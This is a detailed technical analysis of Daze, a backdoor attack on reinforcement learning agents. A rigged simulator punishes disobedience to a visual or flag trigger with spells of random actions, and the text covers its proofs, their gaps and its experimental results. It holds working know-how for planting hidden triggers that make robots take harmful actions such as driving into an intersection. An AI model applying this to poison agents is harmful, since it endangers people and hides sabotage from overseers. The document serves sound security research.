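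Rangi and colleagues' combined attack comes closest to removing this need. It applies to tasks with bounded rewards, where 0 is the lowest possible reward, so the attacker never has to read a reward or identify a bad state. But the attacker does have to write 0 as the reward, which is impossible if the simulator returns only states.

These attackers also want to control the agent's whole policy, so their success would usually ruin its normal performance. A backdoor attacker could instead treat each triggered state as an extra state and choose a target policy that takes the attacker's action there and performs the task normally everywhere else. The impossibility results don't rule this out, because triggers are rare enough that the attacker can alter what happens both when the agent takes the attacker's action and when it doesn't, as Rathbun and colleagues do in Daze.

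## Random actions as a punishment: the Daze attack

An attacker who doesn't know what the victim rewards can't tell which state is worst, but can expect random behaviour to score worse than competent behaviour in almost any task. A Turtlebot with random wheel speeds is bad at crossing an intersection, and would also be bad at hitting things in a demolition game where crashes earn points. Rathbun and colleagues based Daze on this observation. If the agent doesn't take the target action in a triggered state, the simulator replaces its chosen actions with random ones for a while.

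Part of the justification is simple arithmetic. The best action in a state is worth at least as much as the average action, because no average exceeds its largest member. So in every state s there is an action a for which

Q(s, a) ≥ average of Q(s, a′), with a′ drawn uniformly at random

A random action is worth as much on average as the best action only when all actions are worth the same. Whenever the choice of action matters, an agent that knows the task does worse on average if its actions are random. Forcing random actions therefore punishes the agent, and the attacker doesn't need to know which actions are good or why.

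### What the rigged simulator does

The simulator tracks the true state s but sometimes returns a marked version of it, either the triggered state δ(s) or, during a spell of random actions, a dazed state φ(s). The dazed state carries a different mark, such as a fixed pattern of noise. In their MuJoCo experiments, Rathbun and colleagues added a flag to the end of the observation.

The table shows the theoretical form of the process. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′ in the honest simulator, π(s) is an action drawn from the agent's policy in the benign state, and u is a uniformly random action. The attacker chooses the poisoning rate β and the probability p that a spell continues.

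| Agent observes | Agent chooses | Simulator executes | Agent observes next | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| benign state s | any action a | a | benign state s′ | (1 − β) T(s, a, s′) |
| benign state s | any action a | a | triggered state δ(s′) | β T(s, a, s′) |
| triggered state δ(s) | the target action | π(s) | benign state s′ | T(s, π(s), s′) |
| triggered state δ(s) | anything else | u | dazed state φ(s′) | T(s, u, s′) |
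| dazed state φ(s) | any action | u | dazed state φ(s′) | p T(s, u, s′) |
| dazed state φ(s) | any action | u | benign state s′ | (1 − p) T(s, u, s′) |

Suppose the Turtlebot is waiting at the edge of the intersection when the plus sign appears. If it chooses full speed, the simulator executes the action the robot would have chosen without the sign, which is to keep waiting. If it chooses to wait, the simulator turns the wheels at random speeds and returns a dazed state. The agent's choices then have no effect until the daze ends.

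During training, the action that the agent chooses in a triggered state has no direct physical effect and only determines whether the agent keeps control. The robot doesn't crash if the agent chooses full speed and is no safer if it chooses to wait, so the agent never experiences the harm that the target action would do. On a real robot, nothing intercepts the action, so the wheels turn at full speed.

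The mark on dazed states lets the agent distinguish them from benign states and learn that they have a low value. Without it, the agent would seem to be in benign states where its actions had unpredictable results, which could distort what it learned about the benign task. Methods such as TD3 use the estimated value of the next state to update the value of the action before it, so the low value of a dazed state directly lowers the value of the disobedient action that led there. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that this is why Daze worked better against TD3 than against PPO, which relies more on returns collected over many steps.

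In the theoretical version, a spell ends with probability 1 − p at each dazed state. On average, it contains 1 + 1/(1 − p) random actions, including the one in the triggered state, which comes to three when p is 0.5.

If the agent takes the target action in a triggered state with probability q, the state is worth

q × (value of carrying on normally) + (1 − q) × (value of a random spell)

If acting normally is worth more than acting randomly, the agent gains by raising q, so the best choice is q = 1. The two theorems about Daze extend this reasoning to whole policies.

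### Obedience and the null transition

The theoretical version requires an action drawn from π(s), but the simulator has no access to the agent's network. In their practical version, Rathbun and colleagues solve this with a null transition. When the agent takes the target action, the simulator does not advance the environment and returns the same state without the trigger. The agent then chooses an action for this benign state, which provides the required sample from π(s), and the simulator executes it as usual.

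Rathbun and colleagues used an earlier form of this idea in the theory behind Q-Incept, where the target action in a triggered state leads wherever the best available action would have led. Finding the best action requires value estimates learned from the rewards, whereas Daze uses whatever action the agent would have taken anyway. That action may be poor early in training, but in the theoretical version, an agent that takes the target action is no worse off than if the trigger had not appeared.

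The punishment is also weak early in training. An untrained agent often behaves more or less at random, so forcing it to take random actions reduces its reward only slightly. As the agent gets better at the benign task, disobedience reduces its reward more.

In practice, a null transition slightly reduces the agent's return because it uses up a step. It delays later rewards by one step, so the agent discounts them once more. The victim's code also computes a reward for the unchanged state. The Turtlebot would earn nothing for progress on that step, and it would lose another 5 points if it was already in the intersection and the other robot had not yet crossed.

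The earlier two-action example shows how much this delay lowers the value of the target action. With γ = 0.9, at the junction without the trigger, the safe action is worth 9 and the target action, which leads to the crash, is worth 0. In the theoretical version, the target action at the triggered junction is also worth 9. With a null transition, the agent reaches the benign junction one step later, so the target action is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

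If the agent chooses the safe action instead, the simulator picks one of the two actions at random. For a spell of one step, disobedience is worth

0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5

The agent does better by choosing the target action, even though it leads to a crash in the honest simulator.

### Why one random action may not be enough

The delay matters more when most actions are harmless. Suppose the junction had 18 actions, 17 of them safe and one that caused a crash. A single random action would then be worth 17/18 × 9 = 8.5, more than the 8.1 for obeying, so the agent would learn to ignore the trigger.

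A longer daze gives the agent more chances to take a damaging action. If the agent had to pass eight such junctions before it could collect any reward, it would survive eight random choices only 63 percent of the time, so it would lose 37 percent of its expected reward, compared with 10 percent under a null transition. A longer daze also helps the attacker when all actions are equally good in the triggered state, because the agent may still be dazed when it reaches a state where some actions are worse than others.

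In the practical version, the simulator counts the steps instead of ending the spell at random. For tasks with a fixed list of actions, every spell has the same length k, which Rathbun and colleagues set to 8. When the agent disobeys, the simulator executes one random action and returns a dazed state. After seven more random actions, it returns a benign state and the agent regains control.

A longer spell of random actions made the attack more successful in Hopper, a MuJoCo task with continuous actions in which a simulated robot has to move without falling over. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, Rathbun and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 40.3 percent when k was 1 and 92.4 percent when k was 8.

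### Guiding an agent with continuous actions

An agent that chooses from four actions will soon try the target action by chance. Target wheel speeds are harder to find this way. If the Turtlebot chose both speeds at random between −1 and 1, both would be within 0.2 of the target only 1 percent of the time. With six controls instead of two, the chance would be one in a million. A punishment of fixed length would be the same for every non-target action, so the agent couldn't tell which actions were closer to the target.

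Daze therefore makes the spell of random actions longer the further the chosen action is from the target. The distance L is the largest difference in any component of the action, and the number of random actions is k × L, rounded up. The table shows examples for the Turtlebot, whose target action is full speed on both wheels. In these examples, k is assumed to be 8, and the simulator is assumed to accept any action within 0.2 of the target.

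| Chosen wheel speeds | Distance from (1, 1) | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.95) | 0.1 | none |
| (0.5, 0.9) | 0.5 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 8 |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | 16 |

An agent that changes its left wheel speed from −1 to 0 while the right wheel is at full speed halves its punishment, even though it is still far from the target. This gives the learning algorithm a direction to follow, which the attack by Luo and colleagues on continuous actions does not provide.

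The guidance is coarse in two ways. Only the largest difference counts, so the agent gains nothing from correcting one wheel while the other is further off. And because of rounding, a small improvement may not shorten the spell.

Rathbun and colleagues describe the threshold slightly differently in their text and pseudocode. The text compares the distance itself with the threshold, while the pseudocode first multiplies the distance by k, which makes it eight times stricter when k is 8. Under the pseudocode, an action just outside the limit could trigger only one random action, after which the agent would return to a benign state without seeing a dazed one.

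### Why the earlier limits do not rule this out

Several earlier results suggest that an attacker should fail in the two-action example because no outcome is worse than the crash. Rakhsha and colleagues send disobedient actions to the worst state, but here the target action already leads there. Liu and Lai state that an attacker cannot teach the worst policy "without attacking the target action". Daze does interfere with the target action by replacing the crash with a null transition.

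The earlier attackers avoided this because a learner under their control would take the target action at nearly every step, and they would have to intervene each time. A backdoor attack has this problem only in triggered states. The trigger appeared in about 20,000 of the Turtlebot's training steps, so Daze needed at most that many null transitions. That number grows in proportion to the length of training but stays near 1 percent of the steps.

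Triggered states also give the attacker a freedom that is absent elsewhere. In their Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues require that transitions from benign states match the original task once one disregards the trigger:

(1 − β) T′(s, a, s′) + β T′(s, a, δ(s′)) = T(s, a, s′)

T′ is the transition probability under attack. This condition protects the benign task, but it doesn't cover transitions out of triggered states, because the benign task has none. The attacker can therefore choose what each action leads to in triggered states without changing what the agent experiences in benign states. A foam sign doesn't change what happens when a real robot drives at full speed, but in the rigged simulator it can.

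Rangi and colleagues used a two-step task in their impossibility proof. Switching states earns 1 point, while staying earns 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. Under their rules, an attacker who changes only actions cannot make the agent strictly prefer to stay.

Now suppose the trigger appears in state 1 at the first step, with staying as the target action. In the theoretical version of Daze, an agent that chooses to stay then carries on as if it had seen no trigger, so a trained agent would switch twice and earn 2 points. If it instead chooses to switch in the triggered state, the simulator executes two random actions, which earn 1.34 points on average. Staying is therefore better, even though the attacker has changed no rewards.

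The practical version would fail in this task if the null transition used up one of the two steps. The victim's code would give 0.25 points for the unchanged state, and the agent could then earn 1 point by switching. An agent that obeyed would therefore earn only 1.25 points, less than the 1.34 from random actions. In a task with hundreds of steps, losing one would usually matter much less.

An earlier limit, which Rakhsha and colleagues point out, still applies to Daze. If a task never ends and every reward is the same, a period of random actions doesn't reduce the agent's total reward, so the agent has no incentive to do what the attacker wants.

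### A random spell or a known worst state

An attacker who knew the task could combine the null transition with a harsher punishment. The table compares the options at the triggered junction, with random actions lasting one step.

| What the simulator does | Target action | Safe action | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executes the chosen action | 0 | 9 | safe action |
| Sends disobedience to the crash, leaves obedience alone | 0 | 0 | neither |
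| Null transition for obedience, crash for disobedience | 8.1 | 0 | target action |
| Null transition for obedience, state worth 10 for disobedience | 8.1 | 9 | safe action |
| Null transition for obedience, random action for disobedience | 8.1 | 4.5 | target action |

The agent loses 8.1 points by disobeying when the punishment is the crash, and 3.6 when it is one random action. But to use the crash, the attacker has to know that it is the bad outcome. In the fourth row, the attacker guesses wrong and rewards disobedience by mistake, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger. A random action doesn't require this knowledge, because in this example it is right half the time, whichever state is bad.

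Liu and Lai's black-box attacker can avoid a wrong guess by reading the rewards. Daze doesn't need access to the rewards, but its punishment may be milder because some random actions will be good.

Random actions also move the robot only in ways its motors allow, whereas sending it to the worst state can require impossible jumps. The damage is therefore limited to what a few seconds of bad control can do, and may take several steps to build up.

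As a result, the tasks that are hard to attack with Daze differ from those that are hard to attack by changing rewards. An attacker who can add only a limited bonus struggles in tasks where one wrong action is disastrous. In those tasks, Daze's null transition prevents the target action from causing a disaster, and random actions do the most harm. Where single actions matter little, the bonus easily succeeds, but a spell of random actions is a weak punishment. The results against DQN fit this pattern, though two games are too few to establish a general rule. At a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent, Rathbun and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 96.5 percent in Q\*bert but only 74.1 percent in Breakout, where single actions matter less.

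## The proof behind Daze, assumption by assumption

Rathbun and colleagues proved two theorems about the theoretical version of Daze, in which an obedient agent continues as if the trigger had never appeared. The altered process is the task as the rigged simulator presents it, including triggered and dazed states. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

- **Theorem 1.** Every policy that is optimal in the altered process takes the target action with certainty in every triggered state.
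- **Theorem 2.** Every such policy is also optimal in the benign task.

The theorems correspond to the attacker's two aims, success and stealth. With continuous actions, Theorem 1 guarantees only that the agent's action is within the attacker's chosen tolerance of the target, because the simulator counts any action within that tolerance as obeying.

### The steps of the proof

The proof uses a comparison process that has the same triggered and dazed states but never forces a random action. In this process, an agent that disobeys sees the mark of a dazed state but keeps control of its actions.

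1. The best possible values in the comparison process are the same as in the benign task. An agent can ignore the marks and earn what it would earn in the benign task. It can't earn more, because an agent in the benign task could imagine the marks and respond to them in the same way.
2. No policy does better in the altered process than the best policy does in the comparison process. An agent in the comparison process can copy the fate of a dazed agent by choosing random actions itself.
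3. One policy reaches this limit in the altered process. It acts optimally in benign states and takes the target action in triggered ones, so the simulator never dazes it. The best values of benign and triggered states are therefore equal in the two processes.
4. Suppose another optimal policy sometimes disobeyed. Its counterpart in the comparison process would also be optimal, even though it sometimes acted at random. Rathbun and colleagues assume that random actions are never part of an optimal policy, so this is a contradiction.

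The comparisons of value rely on a lemma from Rathbun and colleagues' Q-Incept paper. If a policy's values satisfy the same equation in two processes, the values are equal. This is because the equation makes the difference between the two values in each state equal to the discount factor γ times an average of the differences in the next states. If γ were 0.9 and the largest difference were 10, no difference could exceed 9, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises for any largest difference above zero, so the values must be equal. The lemma needs γ to be below 1. A task without discounting would need another argument, for example that every episode must end.

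Rathbun and colleagues published the proof at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but step 4 has two gaps. It relies on a lemma that extends the assumption about random actions to the comparison process, and that lemma is false as stated. In a triggered state of that process, an agent that plays well afterwards does equally well whichever action it chooses, so choosing at random there is optimal. The proof of the lemma omits this case because it covers only a benign state, "without loss of generality".

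The other gap is that the contradiction doesn't depend on the policy being disobedient. The construction behind step 2 gives even an obedient policy a counterpart that acts at random in dazed states, so the same reasoning would also rule out the obedient policy from step 3.

A shorter argument, which isn't in the paper, closes both gaps. Let V\*(s) be the best possible value of state s in the benign task, and Q\*(s, a) the value of taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that always obeys and otherwise acts optimally receives V\*(s) in the triggered version of s. No policy can receive more, because the simulator executes only actions that were available in the benign task. If the agent disobeys, the simulator starts with a random action, so disobedience is worth at most

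average of Q\*(s, a) over all actions a

This average is less than V\*(s) if at least one action is worse than the best. An agent that disobeys with any positive probability therefore gets less than V\*(s), which proves Theorem 1. In the two-action example, V\*(s) is 9 and the average is 4.5.

Theorem 2 follows because a policy that is optimal in the altered process always takes the attacker's target action in triggered states, and so passes through them as if they were benign. Its choices in benign states earn the same return in the benign task as in the altered process, where that return is the maximum.

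### States where every action is equally good

Rathbun and colleagues call their assumption about random actions "fairly weak", but its formal version is stronger than the proof needs. It requires that if a policy does no better than random choice in some state, another policy has a higher value in every state. The Turtlebot task violates this assumption. If a policy chooses at random on the first step and acts perfectly afterwards, no other policy can do better in the middle of the intersection. The shorter argument needs only that each state has at least one action worse than the best.

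Ordinary tasks can violate this weaker condition too. For example, a robot that has tipped too far will fall whatever its motors do. Rathbun and colleagues give another example, two equally long paths to the same destination, but say the theorems should still hold if the agent can later enter a state where random actions are worse than good ones.

Suppose the trigger in the two-action example appears one step before the junction, in a state where both actions lead to the junction. With γ at 0.9, this state is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the agent disobeys, its first random action does no harm. But every spell in the theoretical version contains at least two random actions, so the agent also acts at random at the junction. Disobeying is worth at most 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, so the agent does better by obeying.

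The reply holds only if the agent is still dazed when it reaches the state that matters. In the theoretical version, a spell can last any number of steps if p, the probability that it continues, is above zero. Even a distant choice therefore gives the agent some reason to obey, though possibly a very small one. If p is 0.5, the chance that the tenth action counting from the triggered state is still random is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 percent.

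In the practical version with a fixed list of actions and a spell length of eight, the tenth action is never random. If none of the first eight actions matters, disobeying the trigger doesn't reduce the agent's return, so the agent will ignore the trigger if obeying reduces its return even slightly. A neural network might obey anyway, because it uses the same parameters in other triggered states where obeying gives a higher return, but the theorems don't cover that.

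Random actions can also be a weak punishment in a state that matters. In one of the small test tasks in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent looking for gold can drink whisky on the way. The whisky makes the agent choose actions at random 90 percent of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Langlois and Everitt (2021) used a smaller grid in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They biased the drunken actions away from the gold because uniformly random ones did less harm there.

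### When obedience costs a step

Obedience is free in the theoretical version, but in the practical version the null transition uses up a step.

The paper doesn't work out when the agent still prefers to obey, but the condition is simple to derive. Let V be the value of the state without the trigger, D the value that the agent loses through the random spell, and r the reward that the victim's code gives for the null step. The two choices are worth

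obedience = r + γV

disobedience = V − D

Obedience is therefore better only if

D > (1 − γ)V − r

The right side is the value lost by waiting one step, minus any reward for waiting. A counterexample needs only two actions. Suppose they lead to states worth 10 and 9.5, neither earns an immediate reward, γ is 0.9, and the null step gives no reward. The best action is worth 9, so obedience, which delays it by one step, is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A single random action is worth 0.9 × 9.75 = 8.775. The agent therefore does better by disobeying, whereas in the theoretical version obedience would be worth 9 and disobedience at most 8.775.

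In this example D is 0.225, while the delay costs 0.9. A longer spell raises D. If every later step offers a similar choice, each random action loses 0.225 at the time it happens, and n random actions lose

D = 0.225 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹)

The total is 0.77 after four actions and 0.92 after five, so the attack needs a spell of at least five actions. A higher discount factor also helps, because later steps are then discounted less.

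| Version | Random actions | Discount factor | Obedience | Disobedience | Agent prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| theoretical | two or more | 0.9 | 9 | at most 8.775 | obey |
| practical | one | 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.775 | disobey |
| practical | five | 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.08 | obey |
| practical | one | 0.99 | 9.80 | 9.65 | obey |

In many realistic tasks, an agent loses little from a one-step delay. In the earlier Turtlebot example, waiting at the edge of the intersection was worth about 73 points with γ at 0.99. A null step with no reward there loses 1% of that value, so the agent has to lose more than 0.73 points during the random spell. It could easily do so, since moving at random might take it into the intersection, where it would lose 5 points a step. If the null step brings the 5-point penalty for entering the intersection too early, the agent has to lose 5 points more during the spell.

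A null step doesn't reduce the agent's return if the task gives the same reward r at every step forever, because the value of such a state is r/(1 − γ) and the right side of the condition is zero. A null step can even increase the return. Suppose a falling robot will earn 1 more point for being upright before its episode ends. If the victim's code also gives a point for the null step, the return is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 for obeying and only 1 for disobeying, so the agent obeys even though random actions can't make its situation any worse.

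With continuous actions, the shorter spells for near misses create another problem, because the agent may do better by narrowly missing the target action than by taking it. Rathbun and colleagues say that varying the length gives the agent a clearer signal without compromising the theorems. That is true if the agent loses nothing by taking the target action, since any random spell is then worse than none. But with a spell factor k of 8 and a tolerance of 0.2, an action 0.21 away from the target brings only two random actions. If each loses 0.225 as in the example, the agent loses about 0.43 from the spell, compared with 0.9 from taking the target action. Its best choice is then to stay just outside the accepted range, where an experimenter would count every attempt as a failure.

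The delay has much less effect on Theorem 2. If the agent always obeys and null steps pay nothing, it experiences the benign task with a slightly lower discount factor:

γ′ = γ(1 − β(1 − γ))

β is the poisoning rate. With γ at 0.99 and β at 1 percent, γ′ is 0.989901. Only a policy that was almost tied with another would be likely to change. If null steps do pay, they also give slightly more weight to rewards for remaining in a state, because the agent sometimes collects those rewards twice.

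### When the victim charges for the chosen action

The theorems assume that the victim's code computes each reward from the action the simulator executed. This makes no difference in the two robot tasks, because their reward formulas use only positions and events such as collisions. But the victim's code normally has access to the action the agent chose, and some reward formulas include a penalty based on it.

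For example, the reward in HalfCheetah, a MuJoCo running task, combines a reward for running forward with an action penalty weighted by 0.1, according to the Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah* page. The agent sets six controls between −1 and 1, and the penalty before weighting is usually the sum of their squares. Rathbun and colleagues' target action sets every control to −1, so its penalty is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points, while setting every control to zero carries no penalty. If the victim's code penalizes the chosen action, an obedient agent loses 0.6 points on the null step.

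Disobedience also loses the agent fewer points if the code penalizes chosen actions rather than executed ones, because a dazed agent can set its controls to zero and avoid the penalty. If the code penalized executed actions, the agent would lose points throughout the spell, at an average of 0.2 per random action in this task.

Other formulas penalize sudden changes. mjlab, a toolkit for training robots, offers a penalty on the squared difference between the policy's current and previous actions. Suppose a Turtlebot with still wheels obeys the trigger by choosing full speed and then returns to zero. Each change adds 2 to the sum of squared differences, so with an assumed weight of 0.1, each lowers the reward by 0.2 points. By contrast, mjlab's penalty on motor forces depends on the forces in the simulator, so it would penalize whatever the simulator executed.

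If c is the extra amount that the agent pays for choosing the target action, the condition for the practical version becomes

D > (1 − γ)V − r + c

Here r is the null-step reward before the extra penalty. Even the theoretical version now requires D to be greater than c, so Theorem 1 no longer holds in every task. A penalty of 0.4 or 0.6 points won't matter if a period of random actions makes a robot fall and lose hundreds of points. It could matter in a task where a few random actions do little harm, and an attacker who can't see the rewards can't check whether it does.

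Rathbun and colleagues describe the practical attack as a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and the original environment. If they put this wrapper around the packaged HalfCheetah task, the package would have computed its control cost from the random action it received. Their results for that task would then not test what happens when the victim computes this cost from the action the agent chose.

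### Which action the learner records

The attack also depends on which action the victim's training program stores with each result. Langlois and Everitt studied learners whose actions are sometimes changed before execution. They proved that tabular Q-learning learns the same values as it would without the changes if it records the executed action and tries every action often enough.

In the two-action example, their result means that a learner that recorded executed actions would not acquire the backdoor. Whenever the simulator executed the crash, the learner would attribute it to the target action, so it would learn that the target action is worth 0 and the safe action 9, with or without the trigger. It would not give a dazed state a low value either, because Q-learning values a state by the best available action and does not account for further random actions.

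Langlois and Everitt found this pattern in the whisky task, where their Q-learning agent recorded the executed actions and learned to drink the whisky. They point out that it would learn to avoid the whisky if it recorded the actions it had chosen, because the randomness would then seem to be part of the environment. Ordinary training code records the chosen action, and a rigged simulator need not report that it executed a different one, so this assumption usually favours the attacker.

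The same work shows a technical problem with the theoretical version of Daze. Langlois and Everitt explain that a changed action can count as part of the environment only if the change depends on what the agent chooses in the current state. When an agent obeys in the theoretical version, the simulator executes the action the agent would choose if it saw the observation without the trigger. The altered process is therefore not an ordinary decision process, and standard guarantees that a learner will find the best policy don't automatically apply. The null transition avoids this problem because the agent sees the benign state and chooses the action itself.

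### When the marks are hard to recognise

The theorems require triggered and dazed states to look different from every benign state. The flag in the MuJoCo experiments guarantees this, but an object in a camera image does not, because a similar object may appear there naturally.

A calculation for the two-action example shows how many natural triggers the practical attack could tolerate. Let n be the share of apparent triggers that are natural. At those, the simulator executes whatever the agent chooses, so the target action is worth 0 and the safe action 9. At the attacker's triggers, with a one-step spell, the target action is worth 8.1 and the safe action 4.5. An agent that can't tell the two kinds apart estimates

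target action = 8.1(1 − n)

safe action = 9n + 4.5(1 − n)

The target action looks better when n is below about 29 percent. This threshold is specific to the example, but it shows that a large difference between obedience and disobedience can outweigh some contrary experience.

If dazed states look benign, the agent's experience of the benign task becomes less reliable. Suppose that 10 percent of the agent's visits to a junction without a trigger happen during an unmarked spell of random actions. The safe action then appears to be worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 8.55, and the crash 0.45. The safe action still looks better, but the gap shrinks from 9 to 8.1. The agent may also learn to avoid places where random actions are dangerous, which could lower its benign return.

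An unmarked spell can also hide the punishment. In the example where the trigger appears one step before the junction, the first random action does no harm. A learner that updates its estimates one step at a time then reaches what looks like an ordinary junction with an ordinary value, so its update gives little sign that disobedience was a mistake. A learner that adds up the rewards over many steps could still detect the loss.

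Stacked images could make marked states harder to distinguish from benign ones. If the victim's code assembles the Turtlebot's stack of eight images, a plus sign that appears in one image will remain in the stack for seven more observations, and a null transition will add a duplicate image. The simulator then can't return the exact benign observation that the theory requires. The agent could still learn from experience that only a sign in the newest image matters.

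### When training stops short of the optimum

The theorems compare finished policies and don't cover how an agent might learn them. They therefore don't establish Rathbun and colleagues' conclusion that deep reinforcement-learning algorithms will meet the attacker's aims because they are designed to find an optimal policy. Theorem 1 is true even with a poisoning rate of zero, when the agent never sees the trigger and so can't learn the response.

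A policy can also be nearly optimal without containing the backdoor. Suppose a task gives about 1 point per step, the trigger appears on 1 percent of steps, and the agent loses 1 point each time it disobeys the trigger. An agent that ignores every trigger loses about 1 point per 100 steps, so it could earn 99 percent of the best possible return with an attack success rate of zero. A larger D further reduces the return of such an agent, but the theorems guarantee only that D is above zero.

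The agent also has to try the target action. Suppose it has 18 actions, prefers one other than the target, and chooses at random 5 percent of the time. It will take the target action in about 0.28 percent of triggered states, or about 56 times in 20,000. Those tries may be enough if the difference in return is clear, but not if it is small compared with the normal variation between episodes. The theorems set no minimum number of triggers or training steps.

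Early in training, the practical version can teach the agent to disobey. D is then close to zero, so if the state has a positive value and the null step gives no reward, the agent loses more by obeying than by disobeying. This incentive reverses as the agent improves, but the agent must still be exploring enough by then to discover that obeying has become the better choice.

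## What the experiments show

The theorems about Daze describe optimal policies, so experiments are needed to find out whether a neural network learns the backdoor in an ordinary amount of training. Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, four Atari games, and their own intersection and ball-carrying tasks. For each task and attack, they trained five agents from different random seeds and scored them over 100 episodes. They trained most agents with PPO, using the default settings of CleanRL, a public code collection. The trigger appeared on 1 percent of steps in tasks with continuous actions and on 0.3 percent in Atari, and the spell factor k was 8.

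### Three simulated robots

In MuJoCo, HalfCheetah must run, Hopper must hop forward, and Reacher must move the tip of an arm to a target. The attacker's target action sets every control to −1, which makes the robots fall over or stop moving. Reacher's returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Measure | Daze | TrojDRL-C | SleeperNets-C | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
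| HalfCheetah | success | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | – |
| HalfCheetah | benign return | 1,627.8 | 604.4 | 1,511.3 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | success | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | – |
| Hopper | benign return | 2,321.5 | 984.9 | 1,931.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | success | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | – |
| Reacher | benign return | −5.1 | −15.8 | −5.3 | −5.4 |

Only Daze planted a reliable backdoor. SleeperNets-C mostly preserved the agents' ordinary performance but taught them almost no response to the trigger, while TrojDRL-C reduced the return on HalfCheetah by about two thirds.

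Rathbun and colleagues do not report how often a clean agent takes the target action, but the failed attacks provide a partial comparison. SleeperNets-C agents saw the same trigger and took the target action at most 7.5 percent of the time, so the tasks themselves do not explain Daze's high rates.

The comparison with reward-based attacks is weaker evidence. TrojDRL and SleeperNets were made for agents that choose from a list of actions, so Rathbun and colleagues adapted them to continuous actions and marked the adapted versions with a "C". They replaced the fixed bonus with an amount proportional to the distance between the chosen action and the target. As printed, their formula gives larger values to actions further from the target, so presumably they subtract this amount. They say they generally chose the settings that worked best for each attack, but they list a single reward constant,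 5, for every task. In the earlier SleeperNets experiments, the constants ranged from 1 to 40.

*Angel or Demon* suggests one reason for the poor results. An agent with continuous controls may rarely take the target action, so rewarding that action has little effect unless the attacker also changes the agent's actions. SleeperNets does not change actions. However, Rathbun and colleagues ran the stronger form of TrojDRL-C, which does change them, and it still failed in most runs on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Reacher has only two controls, which makes the target action easier to find, yet SleeperNets-C scored zero there.

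*UNIDOOR* would have been a more suitable comparison because it covers tasks with continuous actions, including Pendulum and Bipedal Walker, but Rathbun and colleagues cite it without testing it. They also left out Q-Incept, because it picks the action with the highest estimated value from a list and has no simple continuous version. They did not test SCAB, the rigged-opponent attack, which Liu and colleagues report can succeed with only 3 percent of the data corrupted. The MuJoCo results therefore show that Daze beat two improvised baselines, but not how it compares with the best attack that can use rewards.

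The trigger, the flag added to the observation, was also unusually easy to learn, and a real robot has no sensor that reports one. In *UNIDOOR*, by contrast, the attacker sets an existing reading to an extreme value. For example, setting one of Pendulum's three readings to 8 triggers the maximum left torque. Rathbun and colleagues used the same flag for every attack because they wanted to compare attacks rather than triggers, but the results give little indication of how well Daze would work with a subtler cue.

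They also report no drop in benign return, but in HalfCheetah the backdoored agents' average return was 6 percent lower than a clean agent's. If the published spreads describe variation among the five runs, a 95 percent interval for the difference extends from a gain of 34 points to a loss of 251. Five runs can therefore rule out a collapse in performance but not a 10 percent loss.

### Four Atari games

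For the Atari games, the trigger was a 6-by-6-pixel checkerboard in the top left corner of the screen. The target action was to move right in Q\*bert, move down in Frogger, and do nothing in Pacman and Breakout.

| Game | Measure | Daze | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | success | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 88.2% | – |
| Q\*bert | benign return | 18,052 | 17,749 | 17,194 | 17,113 | 17,322 |
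| Frogger | success | 99.9% | 99.2% | 100% | 95.7% | – |
| Frogger | benign return | 479.8 | 437.9 | 476.6 | 373.2 | 380.4 |
| Pacman | success | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | – |
| Pacman | benign return | 591.8 | 457.1 | 525.3 | 427.8 | 628.7 |
| Breakout | success | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | – |
| Breakout | benign return | 465.6 | 456.1 | 489.6 | 495.2 | 476.5 |

The Atari games are a fairer test, because all three rival attacks were designed for agents that choose from a list of actions. Daze, which does not use rewards, came within 2.4 percentage points of the best attack in every game. But Atari games are easy to attack, so near-perfect scores on them do not separate good attacks from very good ones.

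Rathbun and colleagues overstate two of the comparisons. TrojDRL had both a higher success rate and a higher return than Daze in Breakout, although they write that Daze outperformed it across all four games. In Frogger, Daze's benign return was about 3 points higher than that of SleeperNets, and the standard deviations were about 90 to 105, yet they write that Daze "greatly" outperformed every earlier attack on this measure.

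The researchers suggest that returns are high because the random actions make agents more robust, an effect some training methods aim for. But SleeperNets, which executes no random actions, improved on the clean agent in Frogger by almost as much, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

The Frogger results also contain an error. The published standard deviation of Daze's success rate is 3.1 percent, the same as TrojDRL's. Five success rates that average 99.9 percent cannot vary that much, since none can exceed 100. Somebody probably copied the number from the wrong row. The error does not affect the average.

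### How much of the training Daze disturbs

The poisoning rate does not include dazed steps. In HalfCheetah, these made up another 2.0 percent of training, bringing the total to 3.0 percent, or about 60,000 of 2 million steps. The intersection task had the highest share of dazed steps, 2.3 percent, and the ball-carrying task had 1.7 percent. The figures were 0.3 percent in Hopper, 0.19 percent in Reacher, and 0.12 to 0.23 percent in the Atari games.

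Daze altered more steps than the rival attacks at the same nominal poisoning rate, including three times as many in HalfCheetah. Rathbun and colleagues say that raising those attacks' poisoning rates did not help and often lowered benign return, but they give no figures for those runs.

The dazed steps also indicate how quickly the agents learned. In Q\*bert there were 0.4 dazed steps for each appearance of the trigger. One act of disobedience leads to seven or eight dazed steps, so the agents disobeyed only about one trigger in 20 over all of training. They must have learned the target action early, even though the punishment is weakest then.

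### Spell length and poisoning rate

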